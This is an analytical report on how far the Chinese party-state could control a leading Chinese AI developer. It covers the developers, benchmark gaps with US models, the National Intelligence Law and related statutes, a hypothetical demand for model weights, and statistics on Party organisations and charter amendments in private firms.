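# Party-state control of Chinese AI companies, and who would hold a Chinese lead in AI

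## China's AI developers, the party-state, and what it means to hold a lead

China's leading artificial intelligence (AI) models come mostly from companies controlled by founders and private investors. These companies operate in a one-party political system, where officials can direct them through law, licences, small shareholdings, military contracts, Party members on the staff and unpublished orders. The party-state is the Chinese Communist Party together with the government bodies it directs. If one of these companies built AI far ahead of anyone else's, the party-state might control it immediately, only after a delay, or only in part.

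### The developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models close to the best in the world. *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of Chinese share registers by the commercial data firm WireScreen, identifies five independent frontier developers that have pulled ahead of the other start-ups since 2023.

DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using computer models and is owned by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Its R1 model, released in early 2025, was the first Chinese system to alarm American investors. Yang Zhilin, who trained at Tsinghua University and Carnegie Mellon, founded Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, in 2023. Zhipu, better known abroad as Z.ai, is the oldest of the five. Researchers from Tsinghua started it in 2019, and according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it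 became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax, a Shanghai company led by its co-founder Yan Junjie, listed there a day later. StepFun, also in Shanghai, was founded by Jiang Daxin, who came from Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, as did many of China's leading AI figures. None of the five began as a state-owned company, though various kinds of state investors have since bought stakes.

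The incumbents are large technology companies that build frontier models alongside an older business. Alibaba, an online shopping and cloud computing company, makes the Qwen models. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes the Doubao chatbot and Seedance, one of the world's strongest video generators. Tencent runs the messaging service WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models, and has invested in all five independents. Baidu runs China's main search engine and makes the Ernie models. Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, matters less for its models than for its Ascend chips and cloud service, the main domestic substitutes for products from the American chipmaker Nvidia.

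Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, while the American frontier is largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a strong model in June 2026, trained entirely on Chinese chips. Gul suspects that no single Chinese company will ever overtake the Americans on every measure, and that different companies will instead get ahead in different skills, as ByteDance has in video. That would make it harder to say who holds the Chinese lead, since several companies might each lead in a different skill.

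### Where Chinese models stand

The best open-weight models are Chinese. A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. If a model is open-weight, anyone may download its weights. The best American models are proprietary, so users can reach them only through the company's own service.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and proprietary models by finding the first publicly available proprietary model to match each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight field with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, stood at 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. This lag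 grows by a day every day until the next release; Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. The measure also covers only public models, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

Results differ on other measures. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported that China and the United States were close to parity, based on a 2.7% gap in Stanford University's AI Index. According to Fudan University's summary of the index, that was the gap between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and a ByteDance model on Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. When Kimi K3.1 Pro launched in October, Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) noted that one independent tester ranked it behind only one American model.

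Harder tests tend to widen the gap. CAISI ran DeepSeek's V4 model on nine benchmarks in spring 2026, two of which used problems that developers could not have seen in advance, and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test with Britain's AI Security Institute, measured how far Moonshot's July model could get in a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model capability, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind and never less than four. These tests covered different models at different dates, so they do not establish a trend. But American models came out ahead in all of them,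 and "some months behind" is a fair summary of the results.

A Chinese lead is therefore only a possibility, and recent news has made it less likely. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (*The Business Times*, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule with its next flagship model, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation, the practice of training a model on the answers of a more capable one. A US rule in force since 19 November also restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. If Moonshot loses that access altogether, it expects to go a year or more between major releases instead of six months.

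How much this matters for a lead, as opposed to a close second place, depends on where Chinese capability comes from. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides that capability into a homegrown part (domestic chips, talent and data) and a part derived from the United States through routes such as distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. The derived part can bring a follower close to the leader but helps much less with overtaking, because a company in front has no better model to copy. A Chinese lead would have to rest mainly on the homegrown part, and Meituan's all-Chinese training run is at least a sign that this is possible.

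### The party-state

In China the Party stands above the government. The Party's top body, the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, sets the direction, and the State Council, China's cabinet, runs the ministries that carry it out. The Party also chooses who fills the senior posts. The same arrangement holds at each lower level, so a province's Party secretary outranks its governor. Xi Jinping heads the Party, the state and the military commission. A company that objects to a decision from the top of the Party has no independent court or legislature to turn to.

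Five parts of this system matter most for AI companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is both the internet regulator and the office of a Party commission, so its instructions carry state and Party authority. According to a 2025 history of Chinese AI policy by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, the CAC grew after 2020 from a supervisor of online content into the main regulator of data and algorithms, and set up the register in which companies must file certain algorithms. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, advocates for economic growth. It was the second of seven bodies to sign China's 2023 rules on generative AI, after the CAC, and in Chinese bureaucracy the order of signatures indicates rank.

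The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the science ministry jointly control technology exports, so MOFCOM has a say in what a company may sell or send abroad. Provincial and city governments invest in companies and host them. In *China's Approach to AI*, Yu (2026) treats an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show", as the key to the whole arrangement, and describes local governments competing to attract talent and fund AI companies. The People's Liberation Army is the Party's army and answers to the Central Military Commission, not the cabinet. It can buy AI and also lay claim to it.

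These bodies do not always act as one. The CAC's first draft of the generative AI rules, in April 2023, required developers to ensure that all their training data and output were true and accurate, which nobody could have done. Chinese scholars objected in print, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the Carnegie Endowment found many of their suggestions in the softer version released in July. Companies can evidently influence how the party-state regulates them. But the 2023 episode is weak evidence about whether they could sway it on something the leadership regarded as a matter of national power.

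### Holding a lead

A gap of a few months has so far given nobody lasting power, but that could change if AI takes over the work of AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the argument that systems able to replace a laboratory's research staff would build better systems, which would do the research better still. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks this loop into steps, in which a more capable model provides more research labour, which increases total research effort, which produces a more capable model. Davidson leaves open whether the loop would speed up if the stock of computing power stayed fixed. If it would not, a lead remains tied to chips, where Chinese companies are weakest. There is already some evidence of the early stages at Anthropic, an American company, which the research organisation METR examined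 for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as it used to, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise it, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. A company that keeps up twice its rivals' pace adds a year's worth of ordinary progress to its lead every year.

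An AI lead means possessing AI that is clearly more capable than any rival's for long enough to gain lasting power from it. "Possessing" is ambiguous, but in practice it means having the right to decide five things: how the model is used, whether the company releases it, where computing power and money go, which staff may leave, and who takes the profits. Whoever has all five rights holds the lead in the fullest sense, but one person or body need not have them all.

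A single figure for "state control" of Baidu, DeepSeek or Moonshot would hide most of how control over each company is divided. Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users in March 2023. Its founder, Robin Li, had a majority of the shareholder votes and could decide nearly everything about the product, but the general public got access only at the end of August, after regulators had cleared it. On the reported terms of DeepSeek's June 2026 funding round, as WireScreen describes them, commercial investors bought an economic stake in the company but almost no say in its decisions. Moonshot relies on overseas data centres, which gives the US Commerce Department some control over its computing power.

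For the party-state to hold a lead from the start, four things would have to be true together:

1. Officials have the authority to make the decisions that matter.
2. They know that the lead exists.
3. They want to take control of it.
4. They can act before it fades.

Authority gets most of the attention, perhaps because statutes and share registers document it. It needs checking separately for each kind of decision. For instance, the power to block a chatbot's public launch does not by itself include the power to order the company to use its computers for a military project.

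Chinese officials might not know when a company has taken the lead. In the Carnegie Endowment's reading, China's leaders were seemingly surprised by DeepSeek's success in early 2025, even though that model was published. A lead would probably begin with an unpublished model, and may be hard to recognise even inside the company. METR, which had privileged access to Anthropic, reported that much of the evidence allowed several interpretations and left both its own researchers and Anthropic's unsure. An official who reads a company's filings would have far less information.

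The same Carnegie Endowment history describes a cycle in which Chinese leaders loosen their hold on the industry for the sake of growth when they feel technologically weak, and tighten it when they feel strong. A decisive lead would put them in their strongest position yet, so the pattern suggests they would want control. But the pattern rests on a few shifts since 2017, and since 2025 a weak economy has pushed them towards loosening their hold. Officials might also prefer to spread a powerful model through the economy and leave its maker in charge.

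The state may also have little time to take control of a lead. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on sale on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. Twelve days after launch, anyone with enough hardware could run the model, and Beijing could not have recalled it. In 2023 the CAC took about three months to turn draft rules into a final text, which is quick for a regulator. Standing rules solve part of this problem, because a requirement for approval before release works even if nobody in government has noticed that a model is special. A lead sustained by automated research might also grow where earlier leads faded, which would give officials longer to act.

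If officials have the authority but learn of the lead late, or act late, the state gains the lead only after a delay, and the company alone decides what happens in the meantime. If they have authority over the model's release and the company's staff, but not over the model's daily use or the profits from it, the state holds only part of the lead.

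## What Chinese law lets the state demand of a company

The best-known statute behind the first condition, authority, is the National People's Congress's *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). The legislature amended it in 2018 but kept its central duty. It was China's first public law on its intelligence services, though the services already had power over companies. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* describes the law as mostly putting existing practice into writing.

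### The National Intelligence Law, article by article

Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep any secrets they learn about it. Under Article 5, the agencies that do this work are the state security organs, the intelligence branches of the police, and military intelligence. Military intelligence answers only to the Central Military Commission. The army and the Ministry of State Security could therefore make separate requests to a company, and a model delivered to one would not automatically reach the other.

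Article 14 lets these agencies ask organisations and citizens for "necessary" support, assistance and cooperation. English translations give the verb as "request", "require" or "demand". The difference matters less because Article 7 already makes cooperation a duty.

Article 16 allows officers with approval and the right credentials to enter restricted premises, question people, and read or take away files, materials and other items. Article 17 allows them to requisition vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings. They must return these when the task is done, pay a fee, and compensate the owner for any damage.

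Article 10 allows the agencies to work in China and abroad, but sources disagree on how far this binds a company's foreign operations. The Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, in an opinion commissioned by Huawei, argued that the law does not cover Huawei's overseas subsidiaries and employees. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a Swedish briefing on the law, finds nothing to stop it from covering a whole Chinese corporate group, since the parent can instruct its subsidiaries. For an AI developer, the parent matters most. Moonshot rents computing power overseas, but whoever runs the company in Beijing can presumably copy the model weights from wherever they are stored.

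The law's limits on intelligence work are brief and general. Article 8 requires such work to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the legitimate interests of individuals and organisations. Article 19 forbids officers to exceed their powers or disclose trade secrets, and Article 31 makes them punishable if they do.

Under Article 28 of the National Intelligence Law, if someone obstructs intelligence work, the intelligence agency may recommend that their employer discipline them, or the security organs or police may warn them or detain them for up to 15 days. Serious cases can be prosecuted as crimes. The article does not provide for fining the company or closing it.

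### What counts as intelligence work

The National Intelligence Law does not define intelligence, and Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, treats this as its main danger. He contrasts it with the Counter-Espionage Law of 2014, which required companies to prevent and stop spying. The newer law requires them to help state agencies gather information, which he calls a move from defence to offence. Article 2 ties intelligence work to Xi Jinping's "overall" concept of national security, under which almost any military, economic or technological matter can count as a security matter. Tanner also points out that the law does not define "obstruction", so a company cannot know whether it could be punished merely for failing to help.

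Gu Bin, a law professor at Beijing Foreign Studies University, gave the opposite reading in the *Financial Times*. According to The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019), he argued that Article 7 does not authorise pre-emptive spying and that intelligence work "must be defensive in nature". Gu accepts that there is a duty to help and disputes only its purpose. His reading is hard to reconcile with the text, because intelligence work under Article 2 includes supplying intelligence for major national decisions, which goes well beyond defence, and Article 10 provides for the agencies to work abroad.

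Jeremy Daum, of the translation site China Law Translate, made a stronger case for the narrow reading in 2024. He argued that the best clue to the law's focus is Article 11, under which the agencies should collect evidence of conduct that endangers China's security or interests and has some foreign involvement. He doubted that Article 7 was meant to make companies take an active part in gathering information. Article 7 has no penalty of its own, and its phrase "in accordance with the law" may bring in restrictions from other statutes, such as the one protecting personal data. But he did not think any of this would help a company much against a direct request from the security services.

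On that practical point, Daum's critics would probably agree with him. Carlsson thinks refusing is difficult because of basic power relations and custom, and doubts the 2017 law changed much for Chinese citizens. According to the Government of Canada publication, the intelligence services have authority over everyone except the Party's senior leadership and core institutions. The Jamestown Foundation's *TikTok a threat to US national security* (2024) goes further, arguing that ByteDance has no practical means, "legal or otherwise", to resist the Party's pressure. That is too strong as a general claim about Chinese technology companies, since Baidu and others helped soften the generative AI rules in 2023. It may well be right about direct orders from a security agency, but the evidence for it is that no refusals are known, and a refusal might never become public.

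The dispute also matters less for AI models than it did for Huawei, whose critics feared that officials would make it spy on foreign customers. The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws* quotes a statement in which Huawei denied that the government could compel telecoms firms to install backdoors (hidden routes into a customer's network). An AI company ordered to hand over model weights would only have to copy something it already has, without sabotaging anything. The weights would be much like data stored in China, which lawyers told Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, Huawei would find especially hard to withhold.

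### Weights, computing power and staff

Several other statutes overlap with the Intelligence Law, and some suit an AI company better.

The Data Security Law of 2021 is the closest fit for model weights. It defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form, which includes a file of weights. Under Article 35, police and state security organs that need data for national security or a criminal investigation must go through "strict approval procedures", and the holder must cooperate. DigiChina's *Five Important Takeaways From China's Draft Data Security Law* suggested that the draft version of this clause might be a step towards limiting the Intelligence Law, because it at least prescribed a procedure. However, the final text gives courts no role in the approval. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan (roughly $70,000), which is trivial compared with the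 cost of training a frontier model.

The National Security Law of 2015 is vaguer and broader. The duties it lists include giving "necessary support and assistance" to state security, police and relevant military organs, in China Justice Observer's translation. The law is not limited to intelligence work, so Daum's argument from Article 11 would not help a company here. The Cybersecurity Law also requires network operators to assist the police and state security organs, and Tanner thought the two laws together would burden companies more than either would alone.

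Computing power is harder to take under these laws. Article 17 of the Intelligence Law covers only the temporary use of communications equipment and buildings. An agency might stretch that to a room full of AI chips for a short task, but hardly for a training run lasting months. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 provides a much stronger basis. Once the state has ordered mobilisation and its own reserves fall short, it may requisition civilian facilities, equipment and premises, and every organisation must comply. That would include a data centre and its chips.

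Mobilisation, however, needs a formal decision by the legislature's standing committee that the country's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security is under threat. A 2020 revision of the National Defence Law added threats to China's "development interests", which might cover a foreign attempt to block its technological development. But if China mobilised to seize one company's servers, every rival government would know that something important had happened there. In peacetime the party-state would more likely rent the computing power or pressure the company informally.

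Several laws give the state power over a company's employees. Article 7 binds citizens as well as organisations, so an agency can bypass the founder and approach an engineer, who must then keep the request secret. After the legislature deleted the word "enterprises" from a draft of the law, Tanner warned that officials could still approach a firm's employees as citizens. Under the Counter-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, the security authorities may also stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they judge that the departure could harm national security. The mobilisation law goes furthest because it lets the state call most adults to defence service, but only after a mobilisation order.

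Secrecy law restricts releasing a model more than possessing one. ODNI's *Safeguarding Our Future*, a US intelligence summary from 2023, warns that the revised Counter-Espionage Law extends the definition of espionage beyond state secrets to any documents, data or items related to national security, without defining those terms. A developer that passed a powerful model to foreigners might therefore face a spying charge. Carlsson thinks the 2024 revision of the State Secrets Law widened the rules further by adding a category of "work secrets". Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, calls that change a "nothingburger" in the U.S.-China Perception Monitor's *Interview with Donald Clarke*, because work secrets are by definition not state secrets and the Criminal Law had not changed. Clarke seems right about work secrets, but the older category of scientific and technological state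 secrets matters more for AI. If officials put a model in that category, its developer could no longer publish the weights.

Almost all these powers depend on someone in government knowing what to ask for. The Intelligence Law does not require a developer to report an unusually capable model unprompted. The closest requirement in the ODNI summary is a 2021 rule requiring companies to report security flaws found in their systems or software to the authorities, and barring them from publishing the flaws until officials have assessed them. A company that used an advanced model to search its own products for flaws would have to report any it found, and many such reports at once might alert officials to the model.

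### What the state promises private firms

The main law in private companies' favour is the National People's Congress's *Private Economy Promotion Law* (2025), in force since 20 May 2025. NPC Observer's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Promoting the Private Economy* (2025) lists the NDRC, the planning agency, among the law's main drafters. The law gives private businesses the same legal status as other economic organisations. It also puts the promotion of private business under Party leadership and makes the Party responsible for keeping those businesses on the "correct political direction".

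Horsley (2025), in *China's New Private Economy Promotion Law*, identifies some specific promises in the law: a ban on applying new rules retroactively (Article 45), a ban on unlawful fees, fines and other financial burdens (Article 61), and personal sanctions for officials who break the law in their treatment of private firms (Articles 71 to 73). She nevertheless finds little new in substance, since most of the law restates rules that officials were already ignoring. One draft would have required the State Council and local governments to report regularly to the legislature on their progress. Such reporting can improve compliance in China, but the final text omits the requirement.

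The rules on compensation are the most relevant to a company with an AI lead. The government must pay a firm when it breaks a specific commitment to the firm or changes a contract with it in the public interest, but need not pay when a general change of policy destroys the business. In July 2021 the government ordered private tutoring companies to become non-profits, which wiped out billions of dollars in market value, and Horsley sees nothing in the new law that would compensate owners if this happened again. China has promised foreign investors protection against such losses in more than 150 investment treaties. Brookings' *Will China's private economy promotion law reassure its private sector?* (2025), her earlier essay on the draft, notes that no law gives domestic firms the same protection.

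A developer could cite the law if a city government imposed an illegal levy on its data centre, but the law would be much less useful against a state security officer asking for model weights. Horsley found no exemption in the law from the security statutes, and the requests those statutes authorise are lawful if the officer follows the procedure.

### Refusing in court

Chinese companies can sue government agencies, and sometimes do. But the Administrative Litigation Law, which governs these suits, excludes acts of state in fields such as national defence and diplomacy. In 2018 the Supreme People's Court confirmed that companies also cannot use these suits to challenge what the police and state security organs do under their criminal investigation powers. Zhong Lun's *Navigating China's National Security Compliance* explains that state security organs both enforce administrative law and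 investigate crimes. Such an agency, if it expected a lawsuit, could therefore open a criminal case and make its request as an investigator, as long as it had some crime to investigate.

The only remedy in the Intelligence Law itself is to complain. Under Article 27, anyone may report an agency that exceeds its powers, and whoever receives the complaint must investigate promptly and reply. Tanner notes that companies may be able to complain only to the intelligence agencies, and that the law sets out no way to suspend a demand or sue over it. American companies have taken comparable disputes to federal court. Microsoft won an appeal against a demand for data held in Dublin, but Congress then changed the law to require companies to hand over such data.

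Yang looked for a Chinese equivalent in 2019 and found no public example of a company refusing such a request from Beijing, except by leaving the country. A partner at a Chinese law firm, speaking anonymously, told her that China "does not have such a litigation path". Zhong Lun replied that such cases are rare, so the lack of published precedent is normal. Paul Haswell, a lawyer in Hong Kong, thought the legal argument irrelevant, because a company that refuses the state will face consequences "be they legal or more sinister".

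Even if a court took the case, it might not decide on the law alone. Clarke says Chinese judges try to minimise social disruption, and cites studies of injury cases in which judges split the loss between the parties whether or not the defendant was at fault. A judge with that outlook might look for a compromise between a developer and a city government, but would have little reason to obstruct the Ministry of State Security. Companies also rarely want to sue their regulators, because they need to stay on good terms with them.

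### A request for an unreleased model

Suppose a developer in Shanghai has trained a model well ahead of any rival's and told nobody outside the company. An employee mentions it to a contact in state security. A week later, two officers arrive with credentials and ask for a copy of the weights.

Officers seeking a company's model weights would probably cite Articles 14 and 16 of the Intelligence Law. That law refers to "files, materials and articles", which is an awkward description of model weights, so the officers might also cite Article 35 of the Data Security Law, whose term "data" clearly covers them. Officers need approval under either law, but most likely from their own superiors.

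The company's lawyers could first argue that the request falls outside intelligence work, which on Daum's reading concerns threats with some foreign involvement. A Chinese company's unreleased product is not evidence of such a threat. The officers have a good answer in Article 22, which requires the agencies to use science and technology to improve how they sift and analyse intelligence. They want the model for that work, and helping them get it is arguably the kind of support that Article 14 covers.

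Trade secrets are a weaker argument. Article 19 forbids officers to disclose them, which suggests that the drafters expected officers to obtain them. The company's best argument may rest on the word "necessary" in Article 14. If the agency needs to analyse documents, the company could offer a private account on its own servers, or install a locked version at the ministry that officers can use but not copy. The agency would get most of what it wanted, and the founder would keep control of the weights. An agency that wanted to use the model for hacking would probably refuse, because the company could watch its operations.

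If the two sides cannot agree, the agency decides. The company can complain under Article 27, but the law does not require the officers to wait for a reply. Under Article 28, people who obstruct the officers face a short detention or, in a serious case, prosecution, and the company may also be fined under the Data Security Law. A very rich founder might take that risk if those were the only penalties, but the company also needs licences, chips and permission to launch its products, and other parts of the party-state can withhold all of these. The company's real appeal would be political, because the security services have authority over almost everyone below the Party's top leadership, and a patron in that leadership would help a founder more than good lawyers would.

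If the company complies with the order and hands over its model, the state can use its copy without the company's permission, provided it has enough computing power. The company keeps its own copy, the staff and code for building the next version, and the profits. If AI has begun to speed up the company's research, the state's copy may be out of date within months, and officers would have to keep returning for newer versions. An order like this therefore gives the state only part of the lead. To hold all of it, officials would need continuing control over the company's research and releases, which no single article of the Intelligence Law provides.

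### How often officials use these powers

The statutes do not show how often the state uses these powers. Yang reported that Chinese and foreign technology companies routinely receive demands for data, but nobody publishes a count, and Article 7 obliges the companies to keep intelligence requests secret. The lack of court cases could mean that the agencies rarely ask, or that they ask constantly and every company complies.

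The known cases of companies giving data to the Chinese state tend to be ones that ended in a prosecution. In 2005 a Chinese court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison after Yahoo had supplied information about his emails, and outsiders learned of Yahoo's role because the verdict named the company. If a developer handed over its model weights, there would normally be no prosecution, and so no verdict to reveal it.

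## Party committees inside companies: rules, counts and statistical studies

The Party has members on the staff of most large companies. Where there are enough of them, they form an organisation that reports to higher Party bodies. Its members might tell officials that the company has built something unusual, or the organisation might have the power to stop managers from using it as they want.

### Who forms a Party organisation, and whom it answers to

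Under Article 30 of the Party constitution, any enterprise with three or more Party members should form a Party organisation (Zeng, *From Party Policy to Law*, 2026). A handful of members form a branch, and a large company may have a committee with many branches below it. Article 18 of the Company Law requires companies, private or state-owned, to provide the "necessary conditions" for the organisation's activities, but gives the organisation no say in business decisions. The securities regulator's 2018 governance code requires companies listed on the mainland stock exchanges to have a Party organisation and to provide the same conditions (Made in China Journal, 2019).

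A Party organisation answers to the Party bodies above it, and ultimately to the Central Committee, and has no duty to the company's shareholders. In a private firm, Article 33 of the Party constitution gives it fairly modest tasks: carrying out Party policy, overseeing the firm's compliance with the law, leading the trade union and the youth league, and looking after the interests of everyone involved. Much of this resembles the work of a personnel department, though the organisation also holds political study sessions.

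The Party organisation is much more powerful in a state-owned enterprise. Article 170 of the Company Law, in force since July 2024, gives it a "leadership role" and has it discuss major business and management matters. As far as Zeng knows, no other country's national law lets the main political party help run companies in which it holds no shares. The Party had already adopted a rule in 2016 that the Party organisation in a state firm must discuss major decisions before the board does.

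In a state firm, the Party organisation has something very close to a veto. Zeng interviewed lawyers who work in or for state firms, and found that the real discussion happens in the Party meeting while the board's part is mostly paperwork. The threshold for a "major" decision is low, so the Party organisation often gets involved in small ones too. The same people usually sit on both bodies. In more than 90% of the core firms under the central government, one person was both board chairman and Party secretary in 2013–17. A scholar at the Central Party School has argued that none of this erodes the board's discretion, but Beck and Brødsgaard's *Corporate Governance with Chinese Characteristics* (2022), which also draws on interviews with managers and officials, supports Zeng's account.

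Private firms have no equivalent of Article 170. That could change, perhaps before any new law is passed. State firms started writing Party organisations into their charters in 2015, on Party instructions, and legislation followed nine years later.

### How many private firms have one

Published figures for the share of private firms with Party committees range from about half to more than 90%, mainly because they cover different groups of firms. The Party's Organisation Department issues totals, some of which appear in Gan and Tang's *China's Communist Party makes big inroads into foreign-funded firms* (2017). The All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce, the Party-led body that deals with private business, surveys thousands of private firms and reports every year on the 500 largest. MacroPolo's *Party Committees in the Private Sector* compiles the federation's figures and adds some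 from Hangzhou.

| Firms counted | Date | Share with a Party organisation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 largest private firms by revenue | 2019 report | 92.4% | MacroPolo |
| 2.73 million private firms in the Party's count | End of 2016 | 67.9% | Gan and Tang |
| 3,973 private firms in the federation's survey | 2018 | 48.3% | MacroPolo |
| Foreign-funded firms, nationwide | End of 2016 | About 70% | Gan and Tang |
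| Foreign-funded firms in Hangzhou | 2019 | 12% | MacroPolo |

The Party's figure of 67.9% depends on a low count of private firms. Xinhua's *Number of Chinese private firms up 179% in five years* (2019) reports that the national economic census found 15.61 million private firms at the end of 2018, nearly six times as many as the Party had counted two years earlier. The Party's own numbers imply that about 1.85 million private firms had a Party organisation, only 12% of the census total. This estimate is rough because the dates do not match and the number of firms was growing fast. A newer figure also points to low coverage. EHangzhou's *CPC membership reaches over 101 million* (2026) gives a total of 5.43 million primary-level Party organisations at the end of 2025, including those in villages, neighbourhoods and government departments. Even if each were in a different private firm, they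 would cover only about a third of the firms in the 2018 census.

Most firms without a Party organisation probably lack one because they are small. In the federation's survey, 84% of them cited having too few Party members. Party organisations existed in 61.7% of manufacturers but only 26.2% of wholesale and retail firms, and were much more common in the north-west than in the south.

The two figures for foreign-funded firms are harder to reconcile. Officials in Hangzhou, where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based, thought the city's 12% needed "urgent improvement", so they had no obvious reason to understate it. The national figure may leave out many small foreign-funded firms, as the Party's count of private firms seems to.

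The 92.4% figure is the right starting point for the biggest technology companies. Global Times' *China's top 500 private firms see steady progress* (2025) reports that Alibaba's main Chinese company ranked second on the federation's 2025 list. The survey figure may fit a young AI laboratory better, though it is probably larger than most firms surveyed.

These counts don't show what the organisations do. Among the top 500 private firms in MacroPolo's figures, the number taking part in "national strategies", such as rural revitalisation, rose from 384 in 2015 to 471 in 2019. Party coverage stayed at 92–93% over roughly the same period, so new Party organisations cannot explain the rise. The firms seem to have joined these campaigns for other reasons, perhaps because officials asked them to or because they wanted to please officials.

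### What listed companies wrote into their charters

The best statistical evidence comes from company charters, the founding documents that set out who decides what. In 2015 the party-state told state-owned enterprises to write the Party organisation into their charters, and it later published a template. To test which companies complied, Lin and Milhaupt (2021), in *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?*, searched the disclosures of all 3,446 non-financial companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen for amendments made between 2015 and 2018. They checked the results by hand and recorded which of the template's ten provisions each company had adopted.

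Ownership alone does not explain which firms amended their charters. About 10% of the state firms had not done so by the end of 2018, more than three years after the order. Of the 2,438 private firms, 143 (nearly 6%) had amended theirs, although Lin and Milhaupt found no public statement even suggesting that private firms should.

What the firms adopted differed a great deal. Almost all of those that amended their charters took the symbolic provisions, such as a promise to follow the Party constitution. The provisions that would give the Party some power were much less popular, especially with private firms:

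| Provision | State firms that amended | Private firms that amended |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a Party committee | 99.7% | 98.6% |
| Board consults the committee before major decisions | 74.4% | 36.6% |
| Managers consult the committee before major decisions | 41.4% | 13.8% |
| Party may nominate directors and managers | 65.9% | 22.8% |
| Chairman is also Party secretary | 34.3% | 4.8% |

The percentages for private firms cover only the few that amended at all. The 36.6% whose boards must consult the committee are about 53 companies, roughly 2% of all private firms in the sample.

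Lin and Milhaupt call these private amendments "noisy" signals. A firm signals by doing something visible to persuade observers of its loyalty to the Party, which they cannot see directly. After controlling for other differences between firms, private firms with a former official as chief executive or on the board were nearly three percentage points more likely to amend their charters. That is a large effect, since the overall rate is only 6%. But these connections did little to predict which provisions a firm chose. The signal is noisy because knowing that a private firm has written the Party into its charter does not tell an outsider how much power, if any, the Party has gained.

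According to Lin's updated count, nearly 37% of listed private firms had amended their charters to set up Party committees by the end of 2022, but fewer than 5% had adopted provisions that give the committee real power. In December 2019, between the two counts, the Party leadership and the cabinet had called on private firms to set up Party committees, for the first time according to Lin and Milhaupt. It seems that many private firms will do what the Party asks if it requires little of them, but that few volunteer to give up control.

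### Do state and private firms differ?

Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued in 2015 that large Chinese firms have such similar relations with the state that classifying them by owner misses most of what matters. The state often fails to control the firms it owns, because their managers know more than it does and pursue their own interests. Private firms depend on official favour in a country with weak courts. If they are right, we would learn little about who controls China's AI companies from knowing that their founders own them.

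In the charter study, about 90% of state firms amended their charters but only 6% of private firms did, and Lin and Milhaupt themselves accept that ownership still matters. The study therefore supports a weaker claim than SCCEI's *CCP Influence over China's Corporate Governance*, a Stanford University summary of it that stresses how blurred the line between state and private firms has become. The private share later rose to 37%, but this narrowed the gap only for the symbolic provisions. Article 170 has since widened the gap again by giving Party organisations a legal right to deliberate on major business in state firms alone.

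The best evidence for Milhaupt and Zheng's view is that, among private firms that amended their charters, large firms chose a mix of provisions much like that of state firms, while small firms mostly chose symbolic ones. This might apply to the companies that build frontier models, since they are large or growing quickly. However, the evidence covers only the few private firms that amended their charters, and some of those may have been unusually keen to please.

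The sample also leaves out the companies most relevant to this report. In those years Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were listed in Hong Kong or New York, ByteDance and Huawei were unlisted, and several of today's AI start-ups did not exist. The closest group in the study is the information technology sector, where 16.5% of firms had amended their charters, compared with 30% overall. This may simply be because the sector has fewer state firms.

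### Shareholders, managers and investors

Each charter amendment required a shareholder vote, with the support of two-thirds of the shares. Lin's *Institutionalizing Political Influence in Business* examined these votes at 3,537 listed companies over the same four years. The average approval rate for Party-building amendments was 77% among minority shareholders and 53% among foreign shareholders, both well below the overall rate.

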